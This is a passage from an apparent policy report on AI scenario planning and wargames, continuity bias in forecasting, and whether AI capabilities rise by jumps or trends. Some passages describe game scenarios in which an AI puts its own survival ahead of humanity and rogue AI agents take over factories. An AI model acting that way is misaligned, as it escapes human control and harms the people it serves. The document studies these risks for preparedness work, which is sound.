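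Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined its values, which made it willing to put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. The other players therefore didn't know whether they could trust it, and the game did not have to end peacefully. But they had come to simulate a take-off, so the acceleration itself can't have surprised anyone. Adler also pointed out that a human player's plans are probably worse than a real superintelligence's, so the exercise may understate how strange such a break would be.

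In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios for 2030, adapted from a paper that participants received in advance. Three involve superintelligence: rival powers have it, a single power has it, or nobody controls it. In the other two, AI stalls near its current level, or advances but stops short of AGI. Participants discussed these scenarios in groups instead of playing them out as a game in which they could make moves and lose.

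The stall scenario fills a gap in the current British set. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say a global cyber event or another worldwide catastrophe could cause the stall, but the implications they list are rapid growth and the misuse of AI. They leave out the effects of the disaster itself and describe a fairly comfortable future, in which the main advice is to promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences. The report also includes a deliberate halt, but as a recommendation to governments rather than an event they would face.

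### RAND puts a twist in the second turn

RAND's exercises are much shorter and more tightly scripted. In a two-hour "Day After AGI" session, ten to sixteen people usually play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible.

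The players' plans depended heavily on who they thought had attacked. They favoured a forceful response if it was China, including steps to head off Chinese action around Taiwan, but they would need China's help to stop a rogue AI from spreading. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories. This is a well-designed break by the test suggested earlier, which is whether an inject forces players to depart from their plan. Robot Insurgency is also set only 12 to 18 months ahead, sooner than any dated break in the current British scenarios.

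The format's weakness is that players' mistakes can't make the crisis worse, because the second turn is written in advance. A group that recommended confronting China gets the same news as one that waited. At the end, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first response, and some sessions also discuss what the government should have done beforehand. Players can still discover that they have no adequate plan, as many did.

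Players also take over after someone has noticed the crisis and called a meeting, so the exercise tests whether they can decide but hardly tests whether they would have recognised the danger in time. However, noticing and deciding can be hard to separate. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions run with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

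In these European sessions, criminals first exploit an AI model that the players' government has funded. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes available for anyone to download, so the government loses its leverage over the first developer.

### Take-off is not the only break

The exercises introduce their main breaks in different ways:

| Exercise | Source of the main break | When it arrives | Can players fail? |
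|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Players, dice and the judge | Often in the last turns | Yes, including a catastrophic ending |
| AI Futures Project | Script for the take-off, dice for the AI's values | Throughout, at a pace set in advance | Yes |
| Ottawa workshop | Paper written beforehand | Before the discussion begins | No |
| RAND's "Day After" exercises | Script | At the start and again in turn two | They can lack a plan, but cannot lose |

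The AI Futures Project largely rehearses one familiar break. Intelligence Rising's technology tree leads to transformative AI, and most of the Ottawa workshop's scenarios assume superintelligence, so both tend toward the same break. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that their game assumed fast progress and said they told players so in every closing discussion. They chose the pace partly for drama and partly because a game set in 2050 would need a political world that nobody can describe.

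RAND's scripts are more varied. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran Two Moonshots as part of the same series. In it, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already built AGI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, tested a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus starts a pandemic. That pandemic could happen without any take-off.

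Live play adds breaks that written scenario sets lack, particularly theft, military attack and deliberate pauses. But organisers can't rely on players to introduce every kind. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, although the designers pointed to the East India Company as a precedent. A ministry that wants to test a two-year chip shortage has to write it into the exercise and tell the judge not to soften it, because players may not cause one.

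Exercises still rarely include breaks that would make AI less important. Apart from the Ottawa stall, none of those described here centres on a halt in AI progress, a severe market crash or a sudden public rejection of the technology. Exercises about AI risk naturally tend to feature scenarios in which AI becomes more powerful, but a government that depends on AI services could also be badly hurt by losing them.

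### The organisers supply most of the evidence

The people who play these games may accept a drastic premise faster than a real cabinet would, because they are not typical officials. Five of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Groups can request the other exercise through the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a process that also favours people who are already interested. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts.

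The same three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran it, reported their impressions and co-wrote the paper about it. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and say a separate study will use surveys and interviews to measure the game's effect on players. Outside coverage doesn't add much. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) takes its main findings from that paper.

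The designers describe one real-world surprise, the release of ChatGPT. They had run the game for years and were still emotionally unprepared for it, but they say they were able to think it through and adjust their work. This is encouraging, but the experience of three specialists is weak evidence about someone who plays once for an afternoon. These accounts include no comparison between players and similar people who only read a briefing, let alone a randomized one.

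Many exercises also remain unpublished. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations, but its reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the engineered pandemic cover twenty in total. Girven, who works on the series, earlier counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, an average of about six each. Those scenarios included economic disruption, so RAND's unpublished scripts may already contain some of the missing breaks.

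## Why might scenario methods leave breaks out?

In 2005, van Notten and colleagues compared 22 scenario studies and found sudden breaks in 11 of them. Ten of those used an intuitive process, in which groups build stories through discussion and qualitative judgement. The other used a formal process with steps fixed in advance. No study based on a computer model contained a break. The counts appear in the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by RAND researchers of 52 works on scenario planning.

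Half of the 22 studies included breaks, which is more than the complaint about smooth futures would suggest. The link with method is also weaker than it looks, because the agency's review doesn't give the number of intuitive studies. If there were 20, breaks appeared in half of the intuitive studies and half of the formal ones. If there were only 12, breaks appeared in 83 per cent of the intuitive studies and 10 per cent of the formal ones. The result for computer models is easier to believe, since a model fitted to past data carries past relationships forward.

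Studies of national security did worse. In 1999 an American commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman examined 20 of them. According to the European Environment Agency, all 20 tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely explored possibilities that could produce startling results. Eleven used the scenario method associated with Shell or a variant of it, so a method designed to get people away from forecasting evidently did not stop them from extrapolating.

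In the doctoral thesis *Writing on the Wall* (2005), Van Notten concluded that scenarios do not routinely consider breaks. Van Notten also warned against treating recent upheavals as evidence that breaks have become more common, since history is full of them.

### Four explanations for continuity bias

Raskin and Swart (2020), in *Excluded futures*, traced continuity bias to political pressure on analysts and to models calibrated to gradual trends. *Global Discontinuity* later expanded this to four causes. Many scenario writers believe that the world changes gradually, or at least hope that surprises will average out in the long run. They also inherit the caution of science, which requires extraordinary proof for extraordinary claims, although nobody can prove a scenario in that sense. Governments that take part in an assessment have to agree on it, which favours cautious futures. Finally,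 smooth equations are much easier to work with than a model in which society reorganises halfway through the century, and the modellers have often written the accompanying stories too.

The critics' main example is the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios of 2000, which left out the "surprise" and "disaster" futures mentioned earlier. The need for consensus ruled out even imaginative titles for the scenarios that stayed in. Swart, one of the critics, had co-edited the panel's report. There is a practical case for the exclusion, however, because people mostly use climate scenarios as inputs for further modelling. A climate model needs emissions figures for every decade, and those are hard to supply for a future in which governments collapse.

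The critics base the four causes on their collective experience, not on a study that separates one cause from another. One of their cases weakens the political explanation. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large study of ecosystems and human welfare, had a non-governmental structure that gave its writers more freedom, yet its scenarios still followed smooth paths. The critics also say that only the Global Scenario Group's set highlights a restructuring of the world system this century, and Raskin was the first author of that group's 2002 report.

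After two anonymous reviewers raised the point, *Global Discontinuity* conceded that business and military scenarios may pay more attention to surprise. The Hart-Rudman review suggests that this may overstate the attention military scenarios pay to it.

AI scenarios share features with both traditions. They rely much less on large models than climate scenarios do, so the appeal of smooth equations is a weaker explanation for missing breaks. CFG, for example, drew simple growth curves for the computing power behind the largest AI systems, then adjusted them by hand where a story required it, slowing growth after an invasion of Taiwan. If AI scenarios leave out breaks, writers probably omit most of them when choosing which futures to write about.

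### How the British office got from 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science described its 2023 procedure in unusual detail, so readers can see where a break could be left out. More than 70 experts contributed through workshops and reviews.

| Step | Result | How a break can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside trends that seem fairly certain | A background that all scenarios share | No scenario tests what happens if the trend fails |
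| Group the uncertainties | 27 become five | A sudden event becomes one ingredient of a broad theme |
| Give each theme two extreme outcomes for 2030 | 32 combinations | An event that is over by 2030 leaves no trace |
| Check the outcomes against each other in pairs | 13 combinations | An unfamiliar pairing looks incoherent |
| Ask experts to vote | Five combinations | A minority's greatest worry loses |
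| Write the stories | Five scenarios | Writers can put a break back, but nothing obliges them to |

The first step helps explain why the 2024 set contained no abrupt halt in AI progress. The office listed continued improvement in the leading models as one of the "more certain" drivers and assumed it in every scenario. That assumption ruled out a halt before the experts had combined anything, though it was a good forecast, and holding some things constant keeps a scenario set manageable.

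Grouping causes a subtler problem, because all the factors at one end of a scale have to move together. On the scale for access to AI, one end combined control by large companies with a constrained supply of chips and data, and the other combined many small developers with an unconstrained supply. That scale had no place for a sudden chip shortage in a world of small developers, yet this shortage sets off the open-source breakthrough in Unpredictable Advanced AI. The shortage does fit the low end of a different scale, global cooperation, which includes conflict and supply disruption. Still, the story, one of the best in the set, would be inconsistent if the definitions were applied strictly.

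The 32 combinations come from five scales with two outcomes each (2⁵). Judging that two outcomes from different scales cannot go together rules out a quarter of them, one for each of the 2³ = 8 arrangements of the other three scales. If the experts had decided that highly capable AI could never be openly available, for example, they would have removed eight futures. Later judgements remove fewer because they overlap with earlier ones, but four can be enough to reduce 32 combinations to 13.

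Postma and Liebl, management researchers whose work the European Environment Agency summarises, argue that consistency checks systematically exclude surprising or paradoxical developments as logically impossible. This is a serious risk when the rule behind a check comes from experience. Before 2020, for example, an experienced planner might have called a deep recession with rising house prices inconsistent.

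The British experts seem to have applied the consistency check leniently. The office recorded which outcomes they thought fitted together best, yet four of the five final scenarios contain at least one pairing that contradicts those judgments. For example, the experts associated high capability with controlled access, but Unpredictable Advanced AI scores the maximum on both capability and open access. Only AI "Wild West" follows their expectations throughout. The most surprising scenario passed the check, and the office later removed it when merging scenarios for the 2026 edition.

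It makes sense to check scenarios for contradictions. A department learns nothing by testing its plans against a future in which chips are both scarce and plentiful, and readers who notice one contradiction will stop taking the rest seriously. But it is hard to tell a real contradiction from a combination that nobody has seen yet.

### Small disadvantages multiply

The experts voted to help choose five scenarios that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. The emphasis on diversity should make breaks more likely to be chosen, since five variations on the same trend would not be diverse enough. Voting can still leave breaks out, because it counts how many people want a scenario and not how much it matters to them. If each expert could choose five of the 13 candidates, the average candidate would get votes from 38 per cent of the experts. A break that a quarter of them considered vital,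 and the rest ignored, would fall well below that average.

Keeping the number of scenarios small is reasonable in itself. If a department needs half a day to work through a scenario, five take two and a half days and 32 take more than three working weeks. Given 32, most departments would pick a few, with less thought than the experts gave to the choice.

Even a mild disadvantage at each stage adds up. Take a scenario with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of three filters, such as a consistency check, a vote and a final review. If the filters work independently, it survives all three

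0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216,

or about 22 per cent of the time. A smoother scenario with a 90 per cent chance at each filter survives 73 per cent of the time. Nobody in the process needs to dislike breaks for this to happen. For comparison, the average combination in the British procedure had a 5 in 32 chance, about 16 per cent, of getting through the two filters for which the office gives numbers.

The filters may not be independent. If all three measure whether a story feels familiar, a break that passes the first will usually pass the others, and its chance of survival rises towards 60 per cent. The number of breaks that enter the process also matters. If four candidates each independently have a 22 per cent chance, at least one gets through 62 per cent of the time. We should therefore expect filtering to remove only some of the breaks more often than it removes them all. This fits the published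 AI scenario sets, which include some breaks and lack others, better than the idea that scenario methods can't produce breaks.

### A score for 2030 says nothing about the path

A break is a feature of a path, whereas the British scales describe only where things stand in 2030. Imagine two histories of AI capability on a five-point scale, with one score for each year from 2026 to 2030:

- 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4
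- 2, 2, 2, 2, 4

Two scenarios can both score 4 for AI capability in 2030 even if capability rises steadily in one and jumps after four flat years in the other. A ministry could revise its plans every year in the first scenario, but would have to respond to the whole change at once in the second. A temporary shock is even easier to miss. If global cooperation falls from 3 to 1 in 2027 and returns to 3 by 2029, the final score is the same as if nothing had happened, although a year of war or closed ports might have done most of the damage.

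A single end point leaves out how a factor got there. If a factor can be either high or low in each of six years, it has 2⁶ = 64 possible histories, and 32 of them end high. All 32 share the same end point on the scale. Most are probably too erratic to be worth a scenario, but the method includes no way to find the few worth using.

The Government Office for Science itself called the two-outcome scales "unrealistically binary". The five-point scores in the 2026 edition describe the 2030 outcomes in more detail but still leave out how they come about. The office had a reason to concentrate on outcomes, since a scenario that tracks individual advances in AI models soon goes out of date. But an account of how a break unfolds would go out of date more slowly if it left out model names and benchmark scores.

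CFG dropped several breaks when it selected its parameters, then recovered some of them by writing its scenarios year by year. It began with 25 parameters and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It set aside a Chinese move on Taiwan that cuts off chips, a global recession and a public backlash as "upstream" factors, which matter mainly through their effects on other parameters. It did the same with "discontinuous take-off", which it defined as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month.

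Grouping breaks by their effects makes sense if the aim is to avoid counting the same future twice, but it works less well for preparation. A blockade and a loss of investor confidence could slow AI by the same amount, but a blockade calls for stockpiles and diplomacy, while a loss of confidence calls for help with financing. CFG's note on discontinuous take-off says that it mostly raises the chance of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a take-off would also leave governments less than a month to act, which seems at least as important to a policymaker.

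Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. For example, it treated an American-Chinese arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, reasoning that governments would probably not give AI such priority until it was speeding up its own development. Applied strictly, this judgement alone removes 128 combinations. Ruling them out is questionable, because governments can start a race out of fear of what a rival will soon have.

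The later drafting left more room for breaks. One of the finished stories includes an invasion of Taiwan, and in others a major AI incident in the late 2020s shapes what follows. Outside reviewers suggested that an arms race might settle into a long rivalry instead of acute conflict. CFG added the rivalry as a separate ending and kept the conflict.

### Plausible from where we stand now

The British office called a scenario plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen. Many scenario planners prefer this test to a probability, partly because it was meant to keep unlikely futures from being ignored. According to *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016), Shell chose not to attach probabilities to its scenarios in the 1970s because probabilities discouraged people from examining futures that seemed unlikely but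 could be very damaging.

Derbyshire finds a theoretical basis for the practice in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle studied decisions that change the circumstances in which people make them, such as building a weapons system to which a rival will respond. Nobody can repeat such a decision many times and count the results, so Shackle proposed measuring "potential surprise" instead. The decision-maker imagines an outcome and rates how surprising it would be, from zero for something perfectly possible to complete astonishment for something that seems impossible.

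An advantage of potential surprise is that degrees of surprise, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total. Say a planner gives three rival outcomes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, then thinks of a fourth and gives it 10 per cent. The first three now have to shrink, perhaps to 45, 27 and 18. Shackle thought this was wrong, because discovering a new possibility need not make the old ones less possible. With potential surprise, the planner can add the fourth outcome without changing the others.

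This objection to probability is weaker than Derbyshire suggests. A forecaster can reserve, say, 10 per cent for outcomes that nobody has thought of. Shackle replied that a forecaster who does this is merely admitting that the list of outcomes is incomplete. That's true, but the list is more useful with that admission. Shell's practical argument is better, because it concerns what people do when they see a low probability.

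Potential surprise also has a drawback for breaks, because people are supposed to judge how surprised they would be based on their current view of the world. A break changes the structure that makes other outcomes look normal, so people will tend to rate it as surprising even when there are sound reasons to expect it.

Shackle had a partial answer. In his theory, people weigh how surprising an outcome would be together with the size of the gain or loss, and concentrate on the best and worst outcomes that command their attention. They can therefore keep a ruinous outcome in view even if it would be fairly surprising. A plausibility filter, by contrast, can remove a future before anyone has asked how much damage it would do. In the earlier expected-loss calculation, a 5 per cent chance of a tenfold loss deserved about a third of the attention, but a filter based only on probability will often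 exclude it.

A scenario that officials find absurd won't change any plans. The European Environment Agency notes that people's trust in scenarios depends partly on how far the stories build on familiar metaphors and existing beliefs. Even bold writers therefore have to start from something familiar if they want to be heard. This limits how strange a story can be at the start more than at the end.

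The case against probabilities is also weaker for governments than it was for Shell. A review of climate scenarios, which the agency summarises, found that probabilities can help when users are numerous and varied and a few numerical variables distinguish the scenarios, but help less when a small group of similar users explores detailed stories. The British AI scenarios fall in between because they tell detailed stories but are written for every government department.

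### What comes easily to mind

Two well-known biases could keep breaks off the list even before anyone filters it. With anchoring, people start from a reference point and don't move far enough from it. With availability bias, they give too little weight to what they find hard to recall or imagine.

Schoemaker, a decision researcher whose work the European Environment Agency reviews, argued that a detailed scenario gives people a new reference point and makes a neglected future easier to picture. It can also make that future seem too probable. In one of Schoemaker's experiments, people who used scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which suggests that they were less overconfident.

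But the experiment only shows how a scenario affects the people who receive it. Someone has to think of the scenario first, and scenario writers are as prone to these habits as their readers. *Global Discontinuity* points out that COVID-19 prompted a series of scenario studies about pandemics, which came too late to help with that pandemic.

AI scenario writers also respond to recent events. While CFG was revising its work, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open models, and CFG added an ending to its take-off story in which development is more widely spread. This was a reasonable response to new evidence, but the availability heuristic would have produced the same change. Breaks without a recent example are a better test, because writers have to look for them. The chip-factory closures of 2011, which the British office cited but left out of its scenarios, may be one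 such break.

People can anchor on a rising trend as well as on a flat one. The low extreme of the 2023 capability scale was "gradual improvement", so even the most pessimistic outcome was an improvement. People who have watched AI improve quickly for years may treat that growth as normal and find it hard to believe in either a halt or a further jump. However, the published scales and finished stories cannot show what the experts were thinking. To measure anchoring, an organiser would have to give similar groups different starting points and compare the scenarios they wrote.

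### What the client will accept

Clients influence scenarios by what they commission and what they ignore. The European Environment Agency reports, from research on companies, that managers may reject a scenario if it identifies a threat they see no workable way to address. Scenarios with sudden breaks are especially likely to be rejected for this reason, since organisations rarely plan for events that would upset their existing plans.

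Rejecting such a scenario can be reasonable, because time spent on a threat that nobody can influence is taken from other work. But a client who hasn't looked for a response can't know that there is none. Wright and colleagues, who compared a successful scenario project with a failed one, also suggest that frightening managers without offering an alternative can make them hold on to their current strategy more firmly. A writer who knows this has a good reason to leave out a break until there is something useful to say about it.

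The evidence that political clients keep breaks out of AI scenarios is mixed. The British office works inside the government and writes for other departments, yet political caution did not stop it from publishing Take-Off, which describes a dramatic break. It also warned in its 2026 report that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention.

Caution might matter more for breaks that involve a named ally or a current policy. The British scenarios omit a sudden loss of access to American AI models, which would be a useful test of British plans but could be awkward for an official report to describe. We can't tell from the omission alone whether the office found the event too awkward, thought it too unlikely or didn't think of it. Records of the rejected candidates, with the reasons for each decision, would help to settle the question. The office has said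 that 19 combinations failed its consistency check, but a list of them would be much more useful.

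## Has AI moved by jumps or by fast trends, and do some scenarios expect too many jumps?

AI capability has mostly risen along fast trends, and the trends have become steeper at least twice since 2024. Clear one-step jumps are harder to find. Forecasters who were badly wrong in the past two years usually misjudged how fast a trend would rise, and most of them expected too little progress. Their record weakens the claim that AI scenarios exaggerate but doesn't refute it, because a scenario can be right about speed and still contain too many upheavals.

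### Most of the large misses were about slope

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including some of Todd's own. Several came from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

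The AI Futures Project also had to revise its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI's contribution was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

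| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Break or slope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Slope |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Unclear |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 | Slope |
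| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Slope |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | A threshold, crossed early |
| AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast | AI Futures Project's model: under 4% by November 2026 | METR's estimate implies about 1.7 times | A change of slope |

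The last column is a judgement, but Todd's explanation supports it. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, and Todd often forecast something halfway between. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 had the same flaw. The long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the faster trend was real. Extending the 2025 doubling time of 135 days from Claude Opus 4.5 would have given about 39 hours, near the level that Cotra gave only a one-in-five chance of passing.

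Todd also misread the scale. At very low scores, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much improvement as going from 10 to 20. Measuring progress by the odds of a correct answer accounts for this. On Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, the odds would multiply by about 70 between the end of 2026 and 2030. They multiplied by about 23 in the first nine months of 2026 alone, when the best score rose from 40 to 94 per cent. That is roughly three years of the progress Todd had expected, so the forecast was too slow even on the right scale. Progress could still have jumped during those nine months, because two scores don't show the path between them.

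Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and so far there have been none. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Some famous predictions erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent claims, had settled five by September 2026, and four were wrong. All four expected too much too soon, including the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five claims chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they help explain why careful people distrusted bold forecasts that proved more accurate.

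Forecasts can also jump while the technology advances steadily. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, experts' median estimate of when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A planner who follows such surveys could see expert opinion shift sharply in a year when AI itself made only steady progress.

### Other technologies have sometimes jumped a century ahead

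AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, produced the best-known historical study. In 2020 its researchers reported on 37 technological trends, using the years-of-progress measure described earlier. They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress in one step on at least one metric. The first nuclear weapons made the most extreme jump, with several thousand years of progress in explosive power for a given weight. The list also includes the *Great Eastern* of 1858, a steamship far larger than any before it.

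These cases show that big jumps happen, but not how often. The researchers looked for trends in which people suspected a jump, so a randomly chosen technology should have fewer jumps. A jump on one measure may also matter very little. The *Great Eastern*, for example, lost money as a passenger ship, and other shipbuilders took decades to match its size.

The two examples suggest looking for two kinds of jump in AI. One is a new training method, which would resemble nuclear weapons because they used a new physical principle. The other is an unusually large training run, which would resemble the *Great Eastern*, a ship that stood out mostly because its builders decided to make it enormous.

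### The trend has bent upwards at least twice

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of AI capability, then scored each curve on how well it predicted the later data. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that shoots off to infinity. On three of the four measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

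So the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 brought both kinds of break at once. But the three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because software can check the answers automatically. On the fourth measure, models had five attempts at unusual programming problems without outside tools, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch AI had only about a year of data on this measure from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Other accelerating curves also fitted the first three measures well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

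The measures may not be independent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain why both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon began rising faster in 2024. People write benchmarks with current models in mind, and the distances on these scales depend on modelling choices. This objection is fair, but such a flaw is unlikely to explain AI's solution of important open maths problems.

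The second, more recent bend is in pretraining loss, which OpenAI published for 13 of its models in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that on OpenAI's scale the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

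But loss is an unreliable guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, gives figures that show how far the two measures can diverge:

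| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first two models have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, so reinforcement learning and reasoning added roughly a year of progress that doesn't appear in the loss. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four but scores lower than either reasoning model. Someone who tracked only the loss would have missed the 2024 break and could now be overestimating the 2026 one.

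METR measured capability more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

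The figure for the whole industry may be lower partly because of what the index measures. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Anthropic's version contains more programming and long multi-step tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, the faster figure matters more to someone worried about AI doing AI research, and the slower one is a better guide to AI in general.

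### The best candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from the company's chart that the index rose from about 153 to about 161 points. At the earlier rate of about 15.7 points a year, that rise would have taken six months, so the model was about four months ahead of the trend.

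The eight months in the post's title come from a different calculation. Anthropic estimated that growth had become 4.28 times as fast since Opus 4.6, so two months at that pace would equal more than eight at the old one. But a slope that starts at Opus 4.6 uses only the newest results. Starting one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, lowers the estimate to 1.86 times.

Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. This suggests that the jump was limited to one unusually capable line of models, probably larger ones, rather than reflecting faster progress across all of Anthropic's models. METR's later data also fits a jump combined with faster progress, and dprkay estimates that the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the old one.

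The public may see the next jump late. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, describes the November model as a marked step up from Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If Anthropic releases the November model in a few months, users will see the advance all at once, while the company's engineers will have watched it for much longer.

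### A smooth input can have an abrupt effect

Epoch AI's method for building its maths index contains a simple explanation of how steady progress can look sudden. It treats the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take *a* = 1 and let ability start four units below the difficulty, then rise by one unit every six months. The chance of success goes

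2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 per cent.

For the first year, the model fails nearly every time. Over the next eighteen months, its success rate rises to about three in four, although its ability improves at the same rate throughout.

The effect is stronger for long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes 8 per cent of jobs. At 99 per cent, it finishes 61 per cent. An employer who tested the first system would sensibly reject it, and could be surprised a year later by a competitor who had bought the second.

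Rules also create thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. A change from 1.9 to 2.1 times that rate would not show up in METR's data, but only 2.1 meets the condition. In November, Anthropic said it might reach the threshold very soon. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had.

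Mathematics is the most dramatic example. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Those are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one of the seven by the end of 2027.

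The slope of the trend alone doesn't explain an error of 28 years. Todd had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. The gap turned out to be narrow, so models began solving the second kind soon after the first. An open problem also adds to the total only when someone solves it, so models could get steadily closer to solving hundreds of them while the total stayed the same.

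Counting results would have given little warning of the apparent solution of a Millennium problem in September 2026. The month before, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of slope in public discoveries, using January 2026 as a possible turning point. It concluded, as quoted in Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*, that mathematical results had accelerated "somewhat" and that improvements to algorithms showed no dramatic change.

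### DeepSeek and the Hugging Face break-in

Charts of AI capabilities don't show other kinds of surprise. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

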